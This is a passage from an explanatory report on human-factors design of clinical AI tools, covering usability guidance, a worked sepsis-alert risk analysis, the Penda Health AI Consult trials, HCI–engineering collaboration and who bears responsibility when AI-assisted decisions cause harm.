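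The principles can conflict. A doctor who questions the AI about each recommendation will probably understand it better but fall further behind with their work. CIEHF cites a study of an American emergency department where doctors already spent around 40% of their time entering data and less than 30% with patients. Neither publication ranks the principles, and CIEHF did not intend its paper as a how-to guide. A designer has to study a particular ward to learn which principle matters most there.

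In March 2026 a group in Dresden published advice that is closer to a checklist. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarises the work, which Rebecca Mathias, Stephen Gilbert and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI*. They reviewed usability and safety standards, regulators' guidelines and the research literature, consulted experts, and identified seven risks:

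- users misunderstand an opaque output
- users trust the system too much or too little
- users show automation bias
- users lose skills
- the technology puts users under stress
- a hospital gradually uses the device for purposes beyond the approved one ("indication creep")
- users make errors when the system changes or switches between operating modes

The group's seven recommendations cover a device from design to use. The manufacturer should define who will use the device, in what setting, and which tasks belong to the person and which to the system. It should make the results easy to understand, fit the device into existing clinical work, train users where they need it, and provide a safe fallback for when the system fails. After release, it should watch for misuse and over-reliance, correct them, and tell users about every change so they can adjust how they work.

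Indication creep and system changes are useful additions to the eight principles because both can begin long after a device has passed its tests. For example, a hospital might buy an aid for lung screening and within a year use it on scans of patients with a cough. The group has not yet tried its recommendations on real devices but plans to do so next, in pilot projects.

### The methods, applied to a sepsis alert

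Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Suppose a hospital wants software that calculates each patient's risk from routine readings and alerts the ward when the risk is high. The hospital and the numbers below are invented, but the methods are standard.

A human-factors engineer begins by watching the ward, including at night and at weekends, to record work as done, which often differs from work as imagined in the hospital's procedures. The engineer might find that nurses write readings on paper during a round and type them in an hour later, so software that uses those readings would be calculating from old data. Its alerts might also appear on a computer at the nurses' station while the nurses are at the bedside.

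The engineer then does a task analysis, which breaks the work into steps: take the readings, enter them, notice the alert, decide whether to believe it, examine the patient, call a doctor, order tests and antibiotics. For each step, the engineer records who does it, what information they need and how long they have. According to CIEHF, there are more than 100 versions of task analysis. A related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), traces how variation in one activity affects others, such as how a busy round delays the readings and then the alert.

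**Analysis of use-related risks.** At each step, the engineer asks what a user could get wrong, why, and what would happen to the patient. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, explain that for AI devices this analysis should also cover output that users misread or misapply, over-reliance and under-reliance. For the sepsis alert, part of it might look like this:

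| Possible use error | Cause | Harm | Design change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse dismisses a correct alert | Most alerts are false, and the message gives no reason | Late treatment, organ damage or death | Send the alert to the patient's own nurse, with the readings that triggered it | After several false alerts, does the nurse examine the patient who has sepsis? |
| Doctor orders antibiotics on a false alert | The display hides how uncertain the software is | Side effects, and a delay in finding the real illness | Show the confidence level, and ask for an examination when it is low | Does the doctor find another cause that is visible in the notes? |
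| Nurse takes the lack of an alert as reassurance | The readings are out of date | Nobody notices the sepsis | Replace the blank space with a warning that the readings are old | Does the nurse act when a patient gets worse without an alert? |

The first error deserves the most attention, because nurses may have good reason to doubt the alert. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the software raises an alert for 80% of them and for 20% of the other 950. It then produces 40 correct alerts and 190 false ones, so about five in six are false. If nurses act on 60% of alerts, whether correct or false, the alerts lead to treatment for 24 of the 50 patients with sepsis (0.8 × 0.6 = 48%).

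A more sensitive model that caught 90% of cases, with no more false alerts, would raise the total from 24 to 27. If better alerts led nurses to act on 90% of them, the total would rise to 36, though nurses would also examine 57 more patients without sepsis. This comparison somewhat understates what engineers can achieve, because a better model can also change nurses' behaviour. If engineers halved the false alerts, nurses would probably take the remaining ones more seriously.

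Alert fatigue occurs in practice. *A Tool for Evaluating Medication Alerting Systems* cites several studies in which prescribers rejected or ignored most of the recommendations in medication alerts, and warns that irrelevant alerts lead clinicians to overlook critical ones. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that one intensive-care professional may hear more than 1,000 alarms in a shift. CIEHF describes a widely used sepsis model that was much less accurate in an independent test than its developer had reported, and whose many false alerts contributed to alert fatigue.

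In early trials, the engineer tests rough versions of the alert with a few nurses and doctors, changes the design and tests again. HCI researchers often run these trials, and some argue for building the prototypes jointly with the machine-learning engineers. Researchers can use the situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), in which they stop a simulated shift without warning, blank the screens and ask participants which patient has got worse, why, and what will happen next. These three questions match the three levels of awareness. Participants can also rate their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration.

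Validation, the final test, uses the finished product and people who resemble its real users. It concentrates on critical tasks, those where a use error could cause serious harm. For a sepsis tool, nurses and doctors who had no part in the design would each look after several simulated patients, with interruptions, while an observer records how they respond to alerts. Henry and Forton say the tool's maker should also check that clinicians understand what triggered an alert and how confident the AI is in it. In some cases, the maker may need to compare the clinicians' performance with that of people using a similar device without AI.

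After a sepsis alert system is released, the hospital and the manufacturer should track how many alerts nurses act on, how soon they examine the patient, and how many patients with sepsis never triggered an alert, because an hour in a simulator can't reproduce six months of false alerts. If the share of alerts that nurses act on falls from 60% to 30%, the ward has a safety problem even if the model is performing as well as before.

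CIEHF insists that training should not replace good design. A hospital could tell nurses to take every alert seriously, but they would still get the 190 false alerts, and the hospital could blame a nurse who missed a true one.

### What regulators and standards ask of manufacturers

Many of these methods are already part of medical device regulation. In the United States, FDA guidance describes the evidence the agency wants. The guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach if that approach meets the requirements of the law.

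The main document on usability, the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), became final in May, and the agency expects manufacturers to follow it in applications from 1 August 2026. The amount of evidence depends on the risk. *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes three categories of submission and a new decision point on whether the manufacturer has to supply data from a validation test. The FDA also updated its older guidance on how to do human-factors work. The consultancy Emergo by UL says the core of that guidance is unchanged, and manufacturers should still identify critical tasks, reduce risks through design as far as possible, and run a validation test with each distinct group of users.

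The FDA's guidance written specifically for AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft marked "Not for Implementation". It has appendices on transparency and usability testing, and Henry and Forton base their advice on sepsis tools on their reading of it. The FDA put it on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027. Manufacturers have not welcomed the draft, and two large trade associations called it partly redundant with existing guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). Their criticism is reasonable, since the FDA already expected a risk analysis and a validation test for many devices. The draft mainly adds attention to how users interpret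 an output, which matters more for a risk score than for a button on a pump.

Two standards give more detail. IEC 62366-1, an international standard published in 2015 and amended in 2020, sets out a process in which the manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies situations where a use error could cause harm, and evaluates the design during development and at the end. It was not written for AI, but *Usability Engineering for Medical Devices using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology* (2024), a position paper by specialists from Siemens Healthcare, Philips, Stryker and other companies, goes through the standard and adds advice for AI devices. The American standard AAMI HE75, revised in 2025, is more of a design handbook. ANSI, the American standards institute, says that it covers everything from the first concept to monitoring after sale, and that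 hospitals can use it to assess a device before they buy it.

These rules leave out many of the AI tools that doctors use. In September 2026 MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in a regulated way. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices in August, and Taylor reports that the agency plans to draft guidance in fiscal 2027. For now, a doctor who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a patient is using a product that has probably never had a device usability test.

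Medical device rules don't apply to legal research tools, but a law firm could still use human-factors methods. An engineer who watched associates on the day of a filing might find that they check citations only after the partner has approved the argument, when a bad citation is most awkward to remove. Moving the check before the partner's review would be a small change for the firm.

### Objections to the view

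Validation tests are small. The FDA's 2016 guidance suggested at least 15 people from each group of users, and many manufacturers settle for about that number. If one nurse in ten would make a particular error, a test of 15 nurses has a 79% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If one in 100 would make it, the chance is only 14%. Even if none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 nurses and see no errors.

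Human-factors engineers reply that the test is meant to find design faults, not to measure error rates. When one of 15 nurses dismisses a true alert, the observer asks why and may find a confusing message that would mislead hundreds of others. This is a good defence of small trials early in design, but a weaker one of the final test, which manufacturers use as evidence that a device is safe. Monitoring after release is therefore essential.

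A second problem is that the product may change after the test. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can ask for advance approval of future changes. The law firm Knobbe Martens explains that such a plan describes what the manufacturer will modify and how it will assess the modifications. An assessment of the model alone could miss the effect on users. Suppose an update makes the sepsis software catch 90% of cases instead of 80%, but raises false alerts from 20% to 30% of patients without sepsis. The ward now gets 330 alerts instead of 230. If nurses respond by acting on half of the alerts instead of 60%, the software leads to treatment for 22 or 23 patients with sepsis, fewer than the 24 before the update.

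The new human-factors guidance only partly addresses this. Al-Faruque reports that when a modification affects critical tasks, the manufacturer may sometimes give a rationale instead of running a new validation test, if the rationale includes objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. A rationale is reasonable for a new font, but the best evidence for a new alert threshold would come from watching nurses use it. The Dresden group's advice on monitoring and announcing changes would help there.

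Human-factors specialists are also limited by what their employers control and by how few of them there are. A manufacturer can redesign its alert but can't hire more nurses for its customers. Hospitals control their own staffing, but they usually can't alter the software. CIEHF wants hospitals to employ their own specialists, and some have started to. But CIEHF put the number of chartered specialists at a little over 500 in 2021, and their work also covers fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Most hospitals will have to rely on clinicians with some training in the subject, for whom the UK has only recently created a career path.

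The most serious objection is the lack of evidence that human-factors work on AI makes patients healthier. Sujan and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that few human-factors studies of any kind had examined healthcare AI. *Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence Applications in Human Factors Health Care*, a 2021 review, found too little research on whether clinicians used AI correctly or how much it added to their workload, and blamed developers for concentrating on accuracy and speed.

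Recall data do not settle the matter either. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. These appear to be product faults, which supports the engineers who put accuracy first. But manufacturers recall a device when they find something wrong with the device itself, so the figures are unlikely to include cases where a nurse ignored a correct alert.

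Supporters can point out that aviation and other industries use the same methods, and that watching a ward for a week costs little compared with building a model. These are good reasons to do the work before the evidence is complete, but they do not show how many patients it would help. A hospital group could test this directly by installing the same sepsis model on all its wards, redesigning the alert and the work around it on a randomly chosen half, and comparing deaths and antibiotic use.

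## The view that HCI researchers and engineers should design the system together

Supporters of joint design want HCI researchers to work with engineers before anyone has chosen the training data, the labels or the form of the output, because a redesigned interface can still only display what the model produces. For example, nurses may want to know which reading triggered a sepsis alert, but a designer can't show them if the model gives each patient only a single score.

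### Why a finished model is hard to design around

By the time engineers finish a model, they have made many choices that users will notice, including what counts as a right answer in the training data, which errors matter most, whether the software gives a confidence level, and how long it takes to respond. A designer who joins at this stage can reword or move a message. But if radiologists need to tell a new nodule from one that has been stable for years, and the training labels don't record the difference, changing the interface won't solve the problem. The engineers would have to collect new labels and retrain the model. A team close to its release date will more likely add a warning to the manual. The argument for designing the system together is weaker for a general-purpose language model, which engineers can redirect with new written instructions in an afternoon, though somebody still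 has to find out which instructions the users need.

Software teams usually divide their work through separation of concerns. User-experience (UX) designers find out what people need and specify how the product should look and behave, engineers build it, and neither group has to understand the other's work in detail. *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice* (Subramonyam, Im and colleagues, 2022) uses a to-do list to explain why this division doesn't work for AI products. Designers can specify an ordinary to-do list completely. If the list creates tasks from a user's emails, somebody also has to decide whose emails to train on and what counts as a task. The model will sometimes make mistakes that nobody can list beforehand, so the design must let users notice and correct them. Users' needs therefore affect the data and the model as well as the interface.

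### Leaky abstractions

Subramonyam and colleagues collected 280 guidelines for designing AI products, from Microsoft, Google, Apple and others, and found that the guidelines covered what teams should achieve but not how designers and engineers should collaborate. They then interviewed 21 people at 14 organisations, some with fewer than 100 staff and some with more than 100,000. The interviewees were seven AI engineers, six UX professionals, three managers, three data scientists and two research scientists.

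Designers and engineers both had complaints. One AI team devised a detailed scheme for tagging media and gave it to a designer to fit into a voice assistant, but the tags meant little to users and the model needed extensive rework. An engineer called one design document "garbage" because it was so remote from how the software would work. On another project, designers invited themselves to the sessions where experts labelled the training data because nobody else had invited them.

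Successful teams worked around the division by sharing unfinished details. Subramonyam and colleagues call these shared materials "leaky abstractions", meaning improvised documents and prototypes that expose details one group would normally hide from the other. Software engineers usually treat such a leak as a sign of bad design. In these teams, designers gave engineers raw user data, storyboards, rules for labelling data and videos of user tests. Engineers gave designers spreadsheets of raw model output, notes on screen sketches explaining what the software does at each step, and controls for trying different settings. One team predicting patient outcomes first displayed each probability as a number, which its designer thought might confuse users. It then worked with experts to replace the numbers with "high", "medium" and "low", and users responded better. To choose the cut-offs between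 the three bands, somebody had to know how reliable the probabilities were.

The teams also delayed their specifications. A designer on one product asked for ten facial expressions that users could make to control it. The engineers built a rough version, found that three of the ten were unreliable, and offered two others that worked well.

The interviews are good evidence of how the division frustrates people, but weaker evidence that sharing details makes better products, because the researchers relied on the interviewees' own accounts of success. Some interviewees also doubted that early collaboration was practical. One engineer said that designers complain about joining late but are busy when invited early. A manager thought it absurd to stop basic research until somebody found a human need for it. That is a fair point about basic research, but a team building a sepsis alert already knows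 who will use the alert and can visit the ward before training a model.

Xu and Dainoff (2021) report in *Enabling human-centered AI* that many HCI professionals still join AI projects after the requirements are fixed, when engineers can easily ignore their advice. They also say that HCI professionals often know too little about AI to give useful design support. In a longer review, *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) compare the situation to the early 1980s, when developers of personal computer software neglected ordinary users.

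### Penda Health's alerts in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician pressed a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct.

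Penda rebuilt the tool to run in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician may open the alert or ignore it. A red pop-up means a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged. One clinical officer told WNYC, in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, that she would have sent home a baby with a heart defect if the tool had not checked her work.

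Several of the design choices needed knowledge of both the software and the clinic:

- **Timing.** Penda considered running the model only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next, and it was awkward to take it back.
- **Repeated alerts.** In an early version, acknowledging one red alert made the software check the next section before the clinician had finished writing it, which set off further red alerts. Engineers changed the rule after seeing this in testing.
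- **Threshold.** Penda set the level for a red alert by putting examples in the model's instructions. Missing vital signs stayed red. Gaps in the patient's history produced too many alerts, so Penda made that rule more lenient.
- **The green tick.** Without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was on its way.
- **Choice of model.** Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower models that reason better, because late advice is hard to act on.

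Testing before release still missed a serious fault. Penda's staff discovered it by watching clinicians at work: the advice was arriving late because so many people were using the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. During that first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

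From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors than those without it.

| Type of error | First month, before coaching | From 1 March, with coaching |
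|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

With coaching, there was one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Together with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so many errors remained.

Penda started coaching because clinicians were ignoring the alerts. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as colleagues whose software recorded alerts without displaying them. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to help others, told clinicians how they compared with their peers, and gave them weekly feedback. It also asked them to write their notes during the visit, because advice about a prescription is less useful after the patient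 has received the medicine. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

The coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show how much, because Penda had also made the tool faster and improved its instructions, and the clinicians had had more practice. The margins of error for the two treatment figures overlap. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The extra care also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At Penda's rate of about 1,000 visits a day, that would add roughly 57 hours of clinicians' time a day.

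### The later trial

In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. Chance could explain the difference, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran the randomised trial that Sumant Ranji cited in arguing against relying on test scores. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that the trial included 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

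Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Some clinics supplied far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure was 0.77, in the tool's favour (1 means no difference), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Clinicians with the tool kept better records. Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay found in the earlier study may not be permanent.

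The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. More coaching might have led clinicians to follow the advice more often, though the first study, which had coaching, did not show a clear benefit to patients either.

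Getting clinicians to accept more advice can also lead them to accept more harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026), a separate study of AI Consult, found harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, or 7.8% of those reviewed, and 67 of them ended up in the clinicians' final notes. Designers therefore need engineers to tell them how often and where the model gives bad advice.

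None of these studies compared a jointly designed system with one that engineers built alone. Clinicians used the push-button version less, but Penda changed so many things between the two versions that the difference can't be attributed to any one of them.

### Arguments about which discipline the problem belongs to

Some researchers make a broader case for collaboration in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. In OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that alignment methods depend on people as well as algorithms. Engineers train models on people's answers to questions, but those answers can change with the wording. For example, people may judge an action differently if the question includes the word "morally". The paper proposed experiments without any AI. One alignment method has two AI systems debate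 a question in front of a human judge, and researchers can test it by having two people debate instead. Irving and Askell thought a background in machine learning was not enough to run such experiments, and called for social scientists to help.

The Penda study illustrates their concern. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than chance about whether it contained a treatment error (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), even though the researchers had trained them and given them shared examples. Engineers training a model on such ratings would have to decide whose judgement it should learn.

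Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, goes further and claims that alignment simply is a branch of human-centred computing, the field that includes HCI. He points out that the field has spent more than 40 years asking who a technology is for, how to find out what those people want, whether their wants are stable, and how to tell if the technology is good for them. He also states his claim as an equation, apparently as a joke about the habits of AI papers. It describes an aligned AI as the one that minimises

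∫ L(AI, h) dh

where h ranges over what people want and L measures how badly the AI fits it. The hard work is in deciding what belongs in h and how to measure L, and HCI researchers do have methods for that. But Gilbert's claim is too broad if it means that HCI can replace the engineering. Interviews with users won't reveal why a model invents a court case.

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, offer a more practical division, based on three points at which a user needs help. The first is specification, where the user tells the system what to produce and checks that it has interpreted the request correctly. The second is process, where the user can see and change how the system does the work. The third is evaluation, where the user checks and understands the result. In legal research, a tool could first show which courts and years it will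 search, let the lawyer exclude some of them, and then place each sentence of its answer beside the passage that supports it. Engineers have to prepare for all three because, for example, a designer can't add a filter for appeal courts if the database doesn't record which court decided each case.

### The engineers' reply

Jessica Hullman (2024), a computer scientist, answered the HCI claim in a post on a statistics blog. She thinks machine-learning researchers can probably work out many of the narrower human questions themselves, such as how to ask people to compare two outputs. This may be more efficient, since collaboration between the fields is likely to be slow and messy while machine learning moves quickly. She argues that if HCI researchers want influence, they should learn enough machine learning to show what they can add. On this view, knowledge of models is the scarcer skill, and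 an engineer can learn to run a user test more easily than a designer can learn why a model fails.

Penda's experience partly supports her. Korom and colleagues credit the tool's development to Penda's clinical quality and IT teams and the company that supplied its record system, and do not single out HCI specialists. But the model was general-purpose, and Penda could swap it for another. It was harder to learn how the clinics worked, such as when a clinician talks to the patient about treatment. Penda's case is therefore better evidence for making decisions jointly than for hiring people with a particular job title.

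Studies of a single interface also age quickly. OpenAI had released more capable models than GPT-4o by the time Korom and colleagues published their results, and Agweyu and colleagues call their own findings a "temporal benchmark". The error rates will certainly go out of date, and a faster reasoning model could remove Penda's trade-off between speed and accuracy. Other findings should last longer. For example, clinicians will probably find it awkward to reverse advice they have just given a patient, whichever model the system uses.

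Hullman does see a larger role for HCI, which is to question the objective. She compares this to a statistician telling a client that the data cannot answer the question and that they need to collect different data. One of her examples is a system for showing disease outbreaks to global health experts. Its designers expected to display calculated uncertainty, then realised that the bigger problem was uneven data quality between places. The experts knew about this, but the data did not record it, so a better model of the existing data would not have accounted for it.

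### What each side must give the other

HCI researchers and engineers each have information that the other group needs throughout a project, though neither group needs to learn the other's whole field. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Information | Who supplies it | Example | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error patterns | Engineers | The model often mistakes surgical scars for cancer | Where to prompt the radiologist to look again |
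| Confidence signals | Engineers | Stated confidence is reliable for large nodules but not small ones | Whether to show a number, a broad band or nothing |
| Model changes | Engineers | An update will raise the number of alerts by a third | Whether to test with users again, and what to tell them |
| Observed reliance | HCI researchers | Lawyers accept most wrong summaries but reject many right ones | Which model errors to reduce first |
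| Checking cost | HCI researchers | Verifying a citation takes four minutes | How many warnings to give, and what evidence to attach |
| Misuse | HCI researchers | Doctors use an adult tool for children | Which cases to add to the tests, or to block |

Some decisions require information from both groups at once. They include when advice appears, how much accuracy to give up for speed, when the software should decline to answer, and where to set the alert threshold. Suppose a legal tool checks 60 sentences in a draft brief, each citing a case, and six of the cases do not support the sentence. On a sensitive setting, the tool flags five of the six bad citations and 20 good ones. On a selective setting, it flags four of the six and only four good ones. The lawyer checks flags in random order and recognises every bad citation that he or she checks. If h is the number of bad citations flagged,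 n the total number of flags, c the minutes needed to check each one and T the minutes available, then on average

bad citations found = h × min(1, T ÷ (c × n))

The lawyer has 40 minutes, and each check takes four. On the sensitive setting, the lawyer can check only 10 of the 25 flags and finds two bad citations on average. On the selective setting, the lawyer checks all eight flags and finds four, so the selective setting is better.

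Now suppose a designer puts the relevant passage of the judgment beside each flagged sentence, which cuts the checking time to a minute and a half per flag. The lawyer can then check all 25 flags in under 38 minutes and find five bad citations, so the sensitive setting becomes the better one. Engineers can measure h and n, and HCI researchers can measure c, but neither group can choose the right threshold alone. They also need the law firm to tell them whether the lawyer will have 40 minutes.

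## Opposing views on who should answer for harm

Suppose the firm gives the lawyer 10 minutes instead of 40, and a bad citation ends up in a court filing. The lawyer signed the filing, the firm set the time, and the developer chose how many citations the tool would flag. Whether one or all three of them are responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

### Four senses of responsibility

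In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed that the word "responsible" has several meanings, using the story of a drunken sea captain who was responsible for his passengers' safety and then for the loss of his ship. Four of these meanings matter for AI: causing a harm, having the duty to prevent it, owing compensation for it, and deserving blame for it.

A medication error shows how the views differ. The American Medical Association (AMA) worries that an AI system could recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and that the doctor might have no way to check, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. Suppose an AI system recommends the usual dose of a drug because it never received the patient's latest kidney test results. The doctor prescribes that dose, and it damages the patient's kidneys.

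| Sense | Question | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Without whose acts or omissions would the patient be well? | The doctor's, the developer's and the hospital's |
| Duty to prevent it | Whose job was it to stop this kind of harm? | The doctor's, to consider the kidneys; the developer's, to show the date of the test used; the hospital's, to send new results to the program |
| Owing compensation | Who should pay for the patient's losses? | Perhaps the hospital or its insurer, even if its managers were careful |
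| Deserving blame | Who did worse than others could fairly expect? | The doctor, if the screen showed an old date; the developer, if it hid the date |

A person can be responsible in one sense and not in another. Employers usually pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, whether or not a manager did anything wrong. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the scan deserves blame even if the patient is healthy and nobody has a loss to compensate.

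Compensation is also a fixed sum, so if the hospital pays more, the doctor pays less. But a hospital can deserve a great deal of blame for an impossible schedule without reducing the blame the doctor deserves for not looking.

### The case for the professional who signs

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, a senior author of the Boston emergency study, defended the doctor's responsibility in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records. But they argue that deciding what to do about a diagnosis has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports their view that departing from the technically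 correct answer is often good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

This is partly an argument about knowledge. Guidelines and trials reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, little support at home, or goals that no trial measured. A frail man of 85 may refuse an operation that the guideline recommends because he would rather spend the summer at home. The doctor who has talked to him knows this, but the developer and the hospital's managers don't.

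Patients and clients also need one person they can identify. A patient harmed by a lung-screening programme may face a software company, a hospital, an imaging archive and whoever supplied the training data, and each can blame another. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A signature gives the patient someone who has to explain the decision, without the patient first having to read the contracts between the companies.

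The third argument is about motive. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again also thinks about preserving the relationship if things go badly. Economists would put the point about motive more coldly. Let p be the chance that the AI is wrong, d the chance that a second look would reveal the error, L what the professional stands to lose from a missed error, and c the cost of the second look. The professional has a selfish reason to look again when

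p × d × L > c

Liability raises the professional's loss from a missed error. Even a modest penalty should be enough to make a lawyer check a citation, since looking it up takes a minute and will almost certainly expose an invented case. But the effect depends on how likely a second look is to reveal an error. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a second look reveals 90% of its errors, looking again catches an error in 1.8% of cases. If it reveals only 10% of them, the figure is 0.2%, and the penalty would have to be nine times as large to give the professional the same reason to look. For people who can't find the error, the threat of liability is mostly a reason to protect themselves in other ways, such as ordering more tests.

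Professional bodies broadly agree that the human should decide. *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care* (Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues, 2024) sets out the policy of the American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents internal medicine specialists. Medical Economics quotes the ACP's position that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making. According to epocrates, newer ethics guidance says autonomous AI should be rare, should make only simple, low-risk decisions, and should always allow a clinician to step in. The American Medical Association (AMA) goes further by tying the decision to accountability. Its framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), lists accountability among the things patients will rely on physicians for because technology alone can't provide it.

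The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. A lawyer must understand what the tool can and can't do, though not at an expert level, and must check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own rules. It also gives duties to people other than the lawyer who signs the work. Managers of a firm must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must see that lawyers and staff are trained to follow them. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge the client for time spent reviewing an AI draft, whereas a radiologist with a full worklist might not be paid for time spent checking AI output.

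All this makes a good case that the signer has a duty to think about the decision and explain it afterwards, but a weaker case for making the signer pay, because a patient could seek an explanation from the doctor and compensation from the hospital. Parsons and Rodman also say that ownership of a decision is "real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. Employers could easily overlook this condition, which a doctor who signed without time to reason would not meet.

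### The case that developers and deployers should carry more

The radiologist who signs a lung-scan report can't inspect the model, usually can't change its alert threshold and can't add minutes to the shift. Many vendors still write contracts that put the risk on the user. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes a typical disclaimer: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama case about a heart-screening tool, the developer avoided liability because its licence left the final decisions to doctors. Such a clause can affect who pays, but it can't change who caused the harm or give the user more control over the software.

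The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame when a system that he or she had limited control over fails, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which operators took much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that an account focused on those mistakes can leave the panel's design unchanged.

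Ben Green made a related criticism of government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies also cause harm by making flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and by shifting accountability from the agencies and companies that chose the algorithms to the staff who use them. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and would let the public review both before adoption.

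Green wrote about governments, but a hospital could apply the same rule. Before introducing an AI aid for reading lung scans, it would add known AI errors to a trial worklist and measure how many its radiologists catch at their normal pace. If they catch few, the hospital can't honestly describe their review as a safeguard. There is now a good deal of evidence on how often professionals catch such errors.

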